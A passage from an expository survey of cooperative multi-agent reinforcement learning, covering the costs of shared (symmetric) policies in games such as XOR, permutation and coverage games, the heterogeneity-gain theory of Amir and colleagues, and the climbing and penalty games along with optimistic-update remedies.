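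Without such ties, the deterministic half of the theorem follows from the same comparison of small numbers as before. At most one agent can deviate alone without lowering the expected reward, so in any pair of deviating agents, at least one would lower it by deviating alone. That loss is proportional to the agent's probability of deviating. Any gain from both deviating at once is proportional to the product of their two small probabilities, so it is too small to offset the loss.

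If the policy is random, the proof constructs a change that raises the expected reward. At an equilibrium, fixing one agent's random choice to an action it might play leaves the expected reward unchanged. The proof fixes more agents' choices until some other agent first stops being indifferent between its actions, which must eventually happen in a non-degenerate game. Each agent in the fixed group then switches to its fixed action with a small probability, and the other agent switches to its best reply with a small probability. The expected reward rises when they all switch together and stays the same otherwise.

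With two taxis, this group has two members and the gain is easy to find. In a larger group, the gain can be tiny. If five agents must change together and each takes its new action 1% of the time, all five do so at once only once in ten billion tries. Such a policy is unstable in principle, but training that relies on noisy estimates of the reward might take a very long time to find the improvement.

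### How often the best symmetric policy is random

Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate games, to find out how common unstable policies are. They tested 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. In the random games, each payoff depended only on how many players chose each action and was equally likely to be any number between −100 and 100. In the coordination games, the players earned a payoff between 0 and 100 if they all chose the same action and between −100 and 0 otherwise.

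They searched each game 20 times from random starting points. Ten searches used a standard optimiser, and ten used the replicator dynamic, a rule from evolutionary game theory that makes an action more common in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. They took the best of the 20 results as the best symmetric policy. That policy was random, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of the random games, depending on the numbers of players and actions, but it was never random in the coordination games.

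The 36% figure comes from the smallest random games, which have two players and two actions. The formula from the previous section predicts roughly this figure, because it requires the payoff for choosing different actions to be the largest of the three payoffs, which happens a third of the time when they are independent draws.

Few real tasks have randomly drawn payoffs, so these percentages are little guide to how often a team of robots or software agents will end up choosing actions at random. The percentage for coordination games is zero by construction, because their highest payoff always requires identical actions. The experiment does show that a payoff table can have this problem without being specially designed to. For a real task, it is more useful to ask whether the agents do best by acting alike or by dividing the work.

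Emmons and colleagues also measured how much instability could reduce the common payoff. They took the random games with unstable policies, changed each player's payoffs by a vanishingly small amount in the most damaging way, and let all players switch at once to whatever now looked best to them. The original common payoff fell by an average of 56% to 90%, depending on the size of the game. This is a deliberately bad case, but it could arise in the taxi example. If both owners came to prefer the trip home slightly, each would stop tossing coins and drive home, and the reward would fall from 1.5 to 1.

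### Equilibria far below the optimum

The reward at a Nash equilibrium can be far below the best available. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both choose the first action, 100 if both choose the second and 0 if they differ. If both always choose the first action, neither can gain by switching alone. This policy is also a local maximum, since a shared policy that chooses the second action 0.5% of the time earns only about 0.99. Training that starts nearby will stay there and earn a hundredth of the available reward, even though a shared policy that always chooses the second action would earn all of it.

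Similarly, in GAMUT's coordination games with five players and five actions, a single search found the best known policy only about a quarter of the time. At least one of ten searches succeeded in more than 90% of the largest coordination games with the optimiser and in 90% with the replicator dynamic. In small games, restarting from random points can therefore fix a poor local peak with fairly little computation. Restarting does not help when even the best symmetric policy falls short of the optimum.

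The proof also requires that an agent can move an arbitrarily small probability to one action and leave the rest of its policy almost unchanged. A taxi choosing between two destinations can do this, but an agent that picks a number, such as a steering angle, often cannot. Developers commonly have the network output the centre and width of a bell curve, then sample the angle from that curve. Even if the team would do better with one vehicle turning sharply left, the network cannot add just a 0.1% chance of that turn to a curve centred on straight ahead. It can only shift or widen the whole curve, and either change may reduce the reward. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not carry over directly to such policies.

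In tasks with many steps, the theorem treats a complete plan, covering everything an agent might observe, as a single action. Randomising then means choosing a whole plan at random, whereas real agents usually randomise at each step. The two are equivalent for an agent that remembers what it has seen and done, but not for one that forgets.

### Teams and forgetful drivers

The simplest precursor of the theorem comes from team theory, a branch of economics about organisations whose members share a goal. Emmons and colleagues credit Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, in a 1972 book, with the observation that the best joint policy in a common-payoff game must be a Nash equilibrium. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, applied simple properties of these games to elections where voters want the same outcome but have different information.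 If honest voting leads to better decisions than any one voter would make, the best way for the group to vote must do at least as well. Since that way of voting is an equilibrium, strategic voters have no reason to abandon it.

A closer relative is about one person with a bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a driver who must leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. The driver cannot tell the exits apart or remember having passed one, and so has to use the same rule at both. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

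4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, which earns 4/3. Any plan without randomness earns 0 or 1.

The driver at the first exit and the driver at the second are like two agents that share a policy but randomize independently. Piccione and Rubinstein trace this interpretation to John Isbell, who in 1957 described a forgetful decision maker as an organisation of agents with the same interests who act on different occasions.

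Suppose the driver reaches an exit and considers changing the plan at this exit only. Under the plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the chance that this is the first is 3/5. Leaving now is worth (2/5) × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 on average if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which is also 8/5 overall. The driver therefore gains nothing by changing one decision while the other stays the same. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this holds for the best plan in every problem of this kind. Their proof, like that of Emmons and colleagues, shifts a small probability from one action to another.

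This result assumes that changing the driver's choice at one exit would not change the choice at the other. If the driver instead expects to make the same choice at both exits, but still believes there is a 3/5 chance of being at the first, the original plan no longer looks best. The only plan that such a driver would not want to revise is to leave at each exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when judged from the start. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning appealing and neither valid in every case. The distinction is easier to draw for a trained team, because a developer knows whether an update will change one agent's weights or every agent's.

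### The difficulty of finding symmetric equilibria

Later work has used the link between copies and forgetful agents to study how hard these policies are to compute. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds no sharp distinction between an agent that forgets having been in a situation, several copies of one agent, and separate agents that must behave symmetrically. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) analyzes equilibria instead of the best plan because the best plan is so hard to find or even approximate. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), deciding whether a forgetful agent can reach a given reward is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also provide fast methods for a vast range of problems that have no known fast solution.

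If agents may have separate policies, a computer can find the best joint policy by scanning the payoff table for its largest number. If they must share a policy, it has to search over probabilities instead. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender, 2024) shows that for two agents the symmetric equilibria are exactly the points where gradient methods stop. Finding one to very high precision is as hard as finding such a stopping point in general, although gradient descent reaches modest precision in reasonable time. Tewolde and colleagues extend this result to larger teams and conclude that, short of a breakthrough, no general method is much faster in the worst case than gradient descent, which developers can already use to train shared policies.

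Tewolde and colleagues also consider symmetries between actions. Two players each pick a colour and earn 10 if both pick red, 12 if both pick yellow, both blue or both green, and 0 if they differ. Strangers with no way to single out one of the three better colours should pick red, because they would match only a third of the time if they chose among those three at random, earning 4 on average. Two copies of one network can earn 12, because training can settle on yellow for both.

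If the strangers play repeatedly, they can do better than by choosing red. Each starts by picking one of the three better colours at random. After each mismatch, each player either keeps its colour or copies the other's, with equal probability. Once they match, they keep choosing that colour, and their long-run average reaches 12.

A similar rule would let the two taxis share a policy and still divide the work, if they remember the previous day. Each taxi chooses its destination by coin toss until the two drive to different places, and then repeats its last trip every day. On average, they spend one day at the same place before they split up, which reduces their total reward by 1. From the day they split up, they earn the full reward of 2 each day.

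## How the loss grows with more agents and depends on the reward

In the XOR game, two agents that share a policy earn half of the available reward. Kuba and colleagues extend the game to any even number of agents, n, and show that the fraction can become far smaller. Each agent chooses action 0 or action 1. The team earns 1 if all the agents in the first half choose one action and all those in the second half choose the other, and 0 otherwise.

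The optimal joint policy earns 1, because a developer can simply assign one action to each half. Now suppose that all the agents share one policy, with no agent label, and choose action 0 with probability θ. Both winning combinations need n/2 agents to choose 0 and n/2 to choose 1, so each occurs with probability θ^(n/2) × (1 − θ)^(n/2). The expected reward is therefore

2 × [θ(1 − θ)]^(n/2)

As in the XOR game, this is largest at θ = 1/2, so the best symmetric policy is a fair coin toss, and it earns

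2 × (1/4)^(n/2) = 2/2ⁿ

For two agents this is 0.5, as in the XOR game. Each additional pair of agents divides it by four, so it is 0.125 for four agents and about 0.002 for ten.

Counting joint actions gives the same answer. Ten agents that toss fair coins are equally likely to produce any of 1,024 joint actions, and only two of those earn a reward. The number is so small partly because the rule fixes which agents must choose the same action. If the team earned 1 whenever any five agents chose 0 and the other five chose 1, then 252 joint actions would earn the reward, and agents tossing coins would earn 0.246 on average. That average also falls as the team grows, but slowly, and a hundred agents would still earn 0.08. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describe the exponential loss as an extreme case.

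Kuba and colleagues also looked for the effect in simulated robots, where each agent controls some of one robot's joints. They trained their algorithm with separate and with shared weights on two tasks, one with two agents and one with six. Sharing weights lowered the final reward in both tasks, and the drop was larger with six agents. This fits the proposition, but two tasks are weak evidence for a trend, and agents that move different joints have other reasons to need different policies.

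### When every agent must choose a different action

Fu and colleagues call their game with four agents and four actions a permutation game. In the general version, n agents choose among n actions and earn 1 only if all their actions differ. Let the shared policy choose the actions with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Any particular way of assigning the actions to the agents has probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, and there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 such ways, so the expected reward is

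n! × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If two of the probabilities differ, replacing both with their average keeps the sum at 1 and raises the product. The best symmetric policy therefore gives every action probability 1/n, and it earns

n!/nⁿ

For four agents this is 24/256, or 0.094. For ten it is 0.00036, so the team succeeds about once in 2,800 tries. Adding one agent and one action to a team of n multiplies the reward by (n/(n + 1))ⁿ. The factor is 0.44 when a team of two becomes a team of three, and it falls towards 0.37 as teams grow.

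The reward shrinks even faster if each agent must take one particular action. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two groups of N agents, numbered 1 to N within each group. The team earns 1 only if every agent chooses the action that matches its own number. The best shared policy chooses among the N useful actions with equal probability, and succeeds with probability 1/N^(2N). With two groups of five agents, that is about one in ten million.

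### Partial credit

Now change only the scoring of the permutation game. Each of n agents still chooses one of n tasks, but the team earns the fraction of tasks that at least one agent chose. The optimal joint policy still earns 1. If the shared policy chooses task j with probability pⱼ, all n agents miss that task with probability (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. The expected reward is the average over the tasks of

1 − (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ

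This expression rises ever more slowly as pⱼ grows, so shifting some probability from a likely task to an unlikely one raises the average. The best symmetric policy is again to choose every task with probability 1/n, and it earns

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

Ten agents earn 0.65. As the team grows, (1 − 1/n)ⁿ rises towards 1/e, or about 0.368, so the reward falls towards 0.632 but never reaches it.

| Agents | Fixed halves | Any even split | All tasks or nothing | Fraction of tasks covered |
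|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.684 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 | 0.0004 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 0.176 | 0.00000002 | 0.642 |

The table gives the reward of the best symmetric policy in each game. The optimal joint policy gets a reward of 1 in all of them. In both of the last two columns, each agent chooses a task uniformly at random, so ten agents cover 6.5 of the ten tasks on average. The columns differ only because one reward gives credit for each task covered, while the other gives none unless the agents cover all ten.

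For the same reason, a developer whose task is all-or-nothing cannot avoid the collapse by training on partial credit. The best shared policy is the same under both rewards, so it would still complete the whole job only once in 2,800 tries. The loss under partial credit is small only if a partly completed job is useful.

Even then, a large team leaves more than a third of its tasks undone. Adding agents can reduce this loss. If 30 agents with a shared policy choose among ten tasks, they miss any given task with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and earn an average reward of 0.96. Using three agents per task may be reasonable for software agents that cost little to copy, but probably not for taxis.

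The two-agent version of this coverage game has the same payoffs as Tessera and colleagues' Specialisation Game, in which agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0.5 if they choose the same one. They use that game to prove that a shared policy without agent labels cannot earn the optimal reward. Their formula for the policy's expected reward peaks at 0.75, as in the table, so agents lose a quarter of the optimal reward even in the mildest form of the game.

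### When acting alike is nearly as good

An all-or-nothing reward does less damage if the agents can also earn a good reward by all doing the same thing. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose action a, b or c. The team earns 1 if all ten choose a. It earns slightly more, 1 + ε, if one robot chooses b and the other nine choose c. Otherwise it earns 0.

Suppose ε is 0.1. Robots that share a policy get the higher payoff only if none of them chooses a and exactly one chooses b. If they never choose a and each chooses b with probability q, this happens with probability 10q(1 − q)⁹, which is at most 0.387, at q = 1/10. They would earn 0.387 × 1.1 = 0.43 on average, while robots that always choose a earn 1. Mixing all three actions is also worse than always choosing a, because either plan fails if a single robot follows the other. The best symmetric policy is therefore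 the deterministic one of always choosing a, and its loss is only 0.1.

With these rewards, choosing a remains best until ε exceeds 1.58. Above that, the robots do better by choosing randomly between b and c, and the loss becomes large. If the arrangement with a single b had a reward of 10, the best symmetric policy would get 3.87 on average.

For small ε, always choosing a is also stable in the stronger sense of the previous section, because no small change improves the policy even when the robots can change in different ways. All ten must switch away from a together to reach the higher payoff, and the team earns nothing if only some do.

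As with two agents, the loss cannot exceed the difference between the optimal reward and the best reward agents can get by all acting alike. In the ten-robot game, that difference is ε. In the games of Kuba and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, agents that all act alike earn nothing, so the limit is the full optimal reward.

### A test based on curvature

These games differ in how the reward combines the work of several agents. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, develop a more general test. They consider N agents and M tasks, and give each agent one unit of effort to divide among the tasks. An inner rule T combines the agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task. An outer rule U then combines the task scores into the shared reward:

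R = U(T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M))

T and U must both ignore the order of their inputs, and neither may give a lower result when an input rises. If T takes the maximum, a task needs only one committed agent. If U takes the minimum, the team's reward depends on its most neglected task. The permutation game uses this maximum and minimum, has as many tasks as agents, and requires each agent to put all its effort into one task. The coverage game keeps the maximum over agents but takes the mean over tasks.

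Amir and colleagues define the heterogeneity gain as the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when they must all divide it the same way. The loss from sharing a policy can be smaller than this gain, because agents with the same policy can still make different random choices. In the four-agent coverage game, agents that all make the same choice cover one task in four, so the heterogeneity gain is 0.75. The best shared policy earns 0.684, so its loss is 0.316.

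The main condition depends on how a task's score changes when the same total effort is divided less evenly among the agents. The scoring rule is Schur-convex if the score never falls and Schur-concave if it never rises. Many rules add up some function g of each agent's effort. Such a rule is Schur-convex if the graph of g curves upwards, like that of x², and Schur-concave if it flattens out, like that of √x.

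Amir and colleagues prove that teams of differing agents can earn more than teams of identical agents if the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and the reward strictly increases with every task score. The exception is when every best plan for identical agents puts the whole team on a single task. If the inner rule is Schur-concave, differing agents have no advantage, whatever the outer rule.

To illustrate both cases, suppose two agents each have one day to divide between two jobs. In the first case, a job's score is the sum of the squares of the days each agent spends on it. A full day from one agent is worth 1, while two half-days from different agents are worth only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, perhaps because each agent needs time to learn the job. The shared reward is the sum of the square roots of the two scores, which favours progress on both jobs.

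Every plan that the two agents follow identically earns a reward of 1.41. If both split their day equally, each job scores 0.5 and the reward is √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41. If both spend the whole day on the first job, its score is 2 and the reward is √2 = 1.41. If each agent takes one job, both jobs score 1 and the reward is 2, so the heterogeneity gain is 2 − 1.41 = 0.59.

Now suppose that agents tire, so that a job's score is the sum of the square roots of the days each agent spends on it. If both agents split their time equally between the two jobs, each job scores √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41, compared with 1 if each agent specialises in one job. Splitting is therefore better under any outer rule that rewards higher scores, and because both agents do the same thing, one shared policy can carry it out without randomness.

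The proofs follow the same reasoning. For a Schur-concave rule, replacing each agent's effort on each task with the team's average makes the agents in any plan identical without lowering any task's score. Every agent still uses one unit of effort. For a Schur-convex rule, the proof starts from the best plan with identical agents and has as many agents as possible work full-time on one task each, while keeping the total effort on every task the same. This raises the scores unless the agents were all already on the same task.

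The exception matters if the outer rule does not favour balance. Suppose the two agents who need time to learn a job receive the plain sum of the two scores. They earn 2 whether they specialise or both spend the whole day on the first job. Differences between agents therefore help most reliably when the inner rule favours concentrated effort and the outer rule favours even progress across tasks.

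Many tasks lie on the boundary between the two cases. Amir and colleagues discuss a team version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which several commanders distribute troops over battlefields against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Only the total number of troops on each battlefield matters, so identical commanders can do as well as any others. If troops from different commanders fought less well together, the inner rule would become Schur-convex and specialised commanders could do better than identical ones.

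### When agents cannot divide their effort

These theorems assume that an agent can divide its effort among tasks in any proportion. A taxi, however, can drive to only one place at a time, and when effort can't be divided, differences between agents can be valuable even if their efforts add up. Suppose four agents face four tasks, each task's score is the mean effort on it, and the reward is the lowest score. If the agents can divide their effort, they can all put a quarter into each task and earn 0.25, the most any team can earn. If each must choose one task, identical agents all choose the same one and earn 0, while agents that each choose a different task still earn 0.25.

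Amir and colleagues worked out the gains for nine combinations of minimum, mean and maximum, then checked them by training teams of four agents on four tasks. They compared teams with separate networks to teams with one shared network. The table shows the four combinations with the largest predicted or measured gains.

| Rule over tasks | Rule over agents | Predicted gain, divisible effort | Measured | Predicted gain, one task each | Measured |
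|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | Maximum | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | Mean | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The measured gains are close to the predictions, although the largest divisible-effort gains fall slightly short. In the coverage game (second line), the measured gain of 0.75 means that the agents with a shared network all chose the same task. If they had chosen at random, they would have covered 0.684 of the tasks, and the gain would have been about 0.32. As in the XOR game, a shared policy can lose much more once its agents stop randomising.

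Separate networks can also do worse. When eight agents earned a reward only if they all chose the same one of eight tasks, teams with separate networks finished 0.75 behind teams with a shared network. The theory predicts no difference between the best possible teams of each kind, but the teams with separate networks took longer to converge on one task.

### Testing the prediction in learned environments

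Learning to move around is much harder than choosing an allocation in one move, so Amir and colleagues used the same reward rules in a simulated world where two agents steer towards two goals. An agent's effort on a goal depends on how close it is to that goal compared with the other. With the maximum over agents and the minimum over goals, separate networks gained 0.21 over a shared one, averaged over nine training runs. With the mean over goals instead, they gained 0.12. The other seven combinations gave gains close to zero or slightly below it, as the theory predicts.

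With the first of these rewards, agents that shared a network both headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks took one goal each. The advantage of separate networks shrank when Amir and colleagues gave the agents sensors to detect each other, because two copies of one network could then head for different goals.

In a game of tag, two learning agents chased two scripted opponents, and catching an opponent counted as a full unit of effort. Using separate networks produced a gain of 3.47 when the reward required the team to catch both opponents. The theory also predicts a gain when the reward is the average over the two opponents, but the measured gain was only 0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.44 across nine runs, which is too noisy to confirm the prediction.

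Amir and colleagues also built Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), a method that searches for rewards under which differences between agents matter. It trains a team with a shared network and a team with separate networks in the same simulated world and measures the difference in their rewards. It then calculates how small changes to the reward rules would affect that difference, adjusts the rules to increase it, and continues training both teams. The calculation requires a simulator that gradients can pass through, and it added about 25% to the training time.

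In the main test, both rules were weighted averages in which the weight on each input x is proportional to e^(tx), and HetGPS adjusts t. When t = 0, the rule is the ordinary mean. A large positive t brings the rule close to the maximum and makes it Schur-convex, while a large negative t brings it close to the minimum and makes it Schur-concave.

In the world with two goals, HetGPS started with both rules at the mean. Over 13 runs, it raised t for the rule over agents and lowered it for the rule over goals, the combination the theory favours. In three further runs, Amir and colleagues started it from the opposite combination, with t at −5 for the rule over agents and 5 for the rule over goals. After 100 million simulated steps, the search had reversed both rules, with t averaging 23 for agents and −17 for goals.

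The exact size of these numbers means little. For two agents with divisible effort and two tasks, Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is at least

eᵗ/(eᵗ + 1) − 1/2

when t is positive for the rule over agents and zero or negative for the rule over tasks. At t = 5 this is already 0.493, and it can never exceed 0.5, so larger values hardly change the reward. A second family of rules, which raise each input to an adjustable power and add the results, led HetGPS to the same combination of curvatures.

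The search covered only rewards of the form that the theory describes, so it cannot show how common such rewards are in practice. It does show that the predicted effect still occurs when agents have to learn to move. Amir and colleagues also tested a football drill, which is somewhat closer to an ordinary task. They added these rules to a reward for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping a defender away from it. Separate networks gained 1.76 and 1.18 under the two rules that favour dividing the work, and about zero under two others.

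Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained full teams of five on a more conventional football reward, given mainly for scoring and not conceding. In a version without kicking, teams whose players all had the same policy averaged 0.75, where 1 means the team scores in every match. Teams with a controlled amount of difference between players averaged about 1. The loss from sharing a policy is much smaller here than in the permutation game, even though five players have plenty of work to divide. Players with one policy still see the pitch from different positions, and a team can score without dividing roles perfectly.

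The averages come from only three training runs each, and the best team with identical policies also reached about 1 against the scripted opponents. But when Bettini and colleagues matched that team against the best team with differing policies, the team with differing policies won 50.6% of 10,000 matches and had the ball more. In the teams with differing policies, one player learned to stay back as goalkeeper. A shared policy could not produce that role, because any other player in the same position would have made the same choice.

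## When agents with separate policies also miss the best outcome

Separate weights make better joint policies possible, but training may not find them. Zhong and colleagues give a small game in which two agents with separate policies can each make a sensible change and together get the worst result.

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 0 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 2 | −1 |

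Suppose agent 2 plays 0 with probability q. Agent 1 then earns 2(1 − q) on average by playing 0, and 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 by playing 1. Playing 1 is better whenever q is above 0.6, and the same calculation applies to agent 2. So if both agents play 0 more than 60% of the time, the best reply for each is to play 1. For example, two agents that each play 0 with probability 0.7 earn 0.75 on average, but if both switch to playing 1 at once, they earn −1.

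If they continue in this way, they never recover. The best reply to a partner that always plays 1 is 0, so both switch back to 0 and earn a reward of 0, then both switch to 1 again. Starting with different policies does not help here, although it is enough to separate the agents in the XOR game. Agents that start by playing 0 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9 also both switch to 1.

Smaller steps help. Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play 0. The slope of the reward is 3 − 5q with respect to p and 3 − 5p with respect to q. If the agents start at p = 0.7 and q = 0.9 and move by a tenth of the slope each time, they reach p = 0 and q = 1 in five steps and then earn 2. The failure therefore comes from large updates. Zhong and colleagues also illustrate this with a game in which each agent chooses a number and the reward is the product of the two. If the agents start at 1 and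 −1, the reward is −1. Simultaneous gradient steps with a step size of 3 take them to −2 and 2, and the reward falls to −4. With a step size of 0.5, the reward rises to −0.25.

### Updating one agent at a time

Small steps make training slow, so Zhong and colleagues propose updating the agents one at a time, each accounting for the changes already made. In the table above, agent 1 switches to 1 first. Agent 2 then faces a partner that always plays 1, so it plays 0, and the team earns 2.

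If agents update one at a time, and each changes its policy only when that raises the shared reward given the others' current policies, the reward can't fall. Zhong and colleagues prove this for a family of training algorithms, and also prove that the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium. *SeeUPO* (2026), which adapts the approach to language-model agents, notes that convergence to an equilibrium in general requires a random update order in each round, with every order possible. The agents also need separate policies, because an update to a shared network without agent labels changes every agent at once.

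A Nash equilibrium can be a poor result, as in the earlier game where two agents could end up with 1 when 100 was available. Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an equilibrium can fall short of the best outcome by any amount, even when the agents have a common payoff.

### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives the standard example of agents getting stuck in this way. In its climbing game, two agents each choose one of three actions. The last column and last row show each action's average reward against a partner that chooses at random.

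| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 | Average for agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| **Agent 1: action 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| **Average for agent 2** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents choose action 1. A shared policy could easily reach it, since both agents act the same way. But early in training each agent's partner acts more or less at random, so action 1 loses 6.33 on average. Action 3 is the only action with a positive average, so both agents move towards it.

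In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the agents did not both stay with action 3. Once agent 1 mostly chose action 3, agent 2 learned that action 2 earned 6 instead of 5. Agent 1 then learned that switching to action 2 as well raised the reward to 7. The agents stopped improving at that point, because an agent that tries action 1 alone changes the reward from 7 to −30. Action 1 becomes the best choice for either agent only if its partner already chooses it about three-quarters of the time.

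Letting the agents see each other's actions did not help much. Claus and Boutilier also studied learners that kept a separate estimate for every cell of the table. Such an agent can learn that a payoff of 11 is available, but it still evaluates its own actions by what its partner usually does, and its partner does not usually choose action 1.

Agents trained with other methods stop at different points on the same path. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested two policy-gradient methods on this game, and with both, the agents ended up choosing action 3 and earning 5. They probably stopped exploring before agent 2 found the action that would have raised their reward.

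### Relative overgeneralisation

Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium because each agent's part in it does better when the others act arbitrarily. They credit the term to Wiegand (2004).

Heavy penalties make the problem worse, but it can occur without them. In one of Wei and Luke's examples, two agents earn 10 if both choose action a. If neither chooses a, they earn between 5 and 7, with 7 for both choosing c. If only one chooses a, they earn 0. With a partner that chooses at random, action a averages 3.33, b averages 3.67 and c averages 4.33, so both agents tend to choose c and earn 7.

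In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same reward. They earn 10 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 3, 2 if both choose action 2, and a penalty k if one chooses action 1 and the other action 3. All other pairs earn 0. Against a partner who picks each action equally often, actions 1 and 3 each average (10 + k)/3 and action 2 averages 2/3. Action 2, which never risks the penalty, therefore has the highest average when k is below −8.

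### Optimistic updates

One remedy is for each agent to judge an action by its best result instead of its average. In the climbing game, the best results for agent 1's three actions are 11, 7 and 6, and for agent 2's they are 11, 7 and 5, so both agents would choose action 1.

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to policy gradients by changing the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Normally a positive advantage makes an action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The method sets every negative advantage to zero, so a reward of −30 no longer makes action 1 less likely, while a reward of 11 still makes it more likely.

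They gave each agent its own network and had the agents play 25 rounds of each game. The table shows the average reward per round, which is at most 11 in the climbing game and 10 in the penalty game. Their method builds on ordinary MAPPO. HAPPO and HATRPO update the agents in sequence.

| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game, k = 0 | Penalty game, k from −25 to −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 7 | 10 | 2 |
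| HAPPO | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| HATRPO | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Optimistic updates | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Sequential updating did not solve the climbing game, as one would expect from a method that guarantees only an equilibrium. HATRPO did not even reach an equilibrium, since the agents earned 6 per round when agent 1 could have raised the reward to 7 by changing only its own action. The guarantee holds for an idealised version of the algorithm, which practical versions only approximate.

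Two general methods for encouraging exploration also earned only 7 per round in the climbing game. Exploring more is not enough if the agents still judge each action by its average result. On larger tasks, including simulated robots and Overcooked, Zhao and colleagues' method beat the main comparison methods on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. It learned more slowly at first on the robots because it discards the information in bad results.

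*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses optimism only for exploration. Each agent has a second network that estimates the best reward available from each action. These estimates mainly move upwards, when a result exceeds them. The agent uses this network to choose its exploratory actions and an ordinary network to choose the rest.

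The test game pays 8 if both agents choose action 1, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX, one of the value-splitting methods described earlier, estimated the value of both choosing action 1 at −7.76 with ordinary exploration and 7.8 with optimistic exploration. The first estimate was far too low because random exploration seldom produces that pair of actions, and a network is most accurate on the pairs that appear most often in its training data.

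Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a hunting task, where two predators must strike at the same moment to earn a reward of 10 and a predator that strikes alone receives a penalty. Predators trained with QMIX learned to do nothing and earned 0 under ordinary exploration, but they learned to hunt under optimistic exploration, even when the penalty was 4.

### When optimism misleads

An ordinary learner in the climbing game is right to choose action 3 while its partner behaves at random. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats optimistic updates as a form of risk-seeking, in which an agent accepts likely losses now for an outcome that its partner may later make possible.

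The gamble is bad if the high reward came from luck rather than the partner's action. Suppose an action gives a reward of 20 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, whatever the partner does. Its average reward is −7, but a learner that keeps only the best result would value it at 20. Wei and Luke therefore start with optimistic agents and gradually shift them towards valuing actions by their average reward as their partners become more predictable. Zhao and colleagues' method can be set to count a fraction of each negative advantage, but they leave using this with random rewards to future work.

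Optimism can also fail when several outcomes are equally good. In the penalty game, actions 1 and 3 both have a best result of 10, so a purely optimistic agent has no reason to prefer the one its partner prefers. Claus and Boutilier found that such agents did poorly with k = −10. When the agents also weighted each action by how likely their partner was to match it, they reached one of the best outcomes every time.

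### Unlucky samples

Training can go wrong even when the best action also earns the most on average. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) gives an example in which two agents have separate payoffs but agree on the best outcome. Both earn 12 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A earns 0 and the other earns 6. Against a partner that chooses at random, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so both agents should move towards A.

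Now suppose the two agents play four rounds before updating, and happen to choose different actions from each other in every round. Each agent sees A earn 0 and B earn 6, and moves towards B. If both choose at random, this happens in one batch out of 16. Each agent may have tried both actions equally often, so neither could detect the problem from its own choices.

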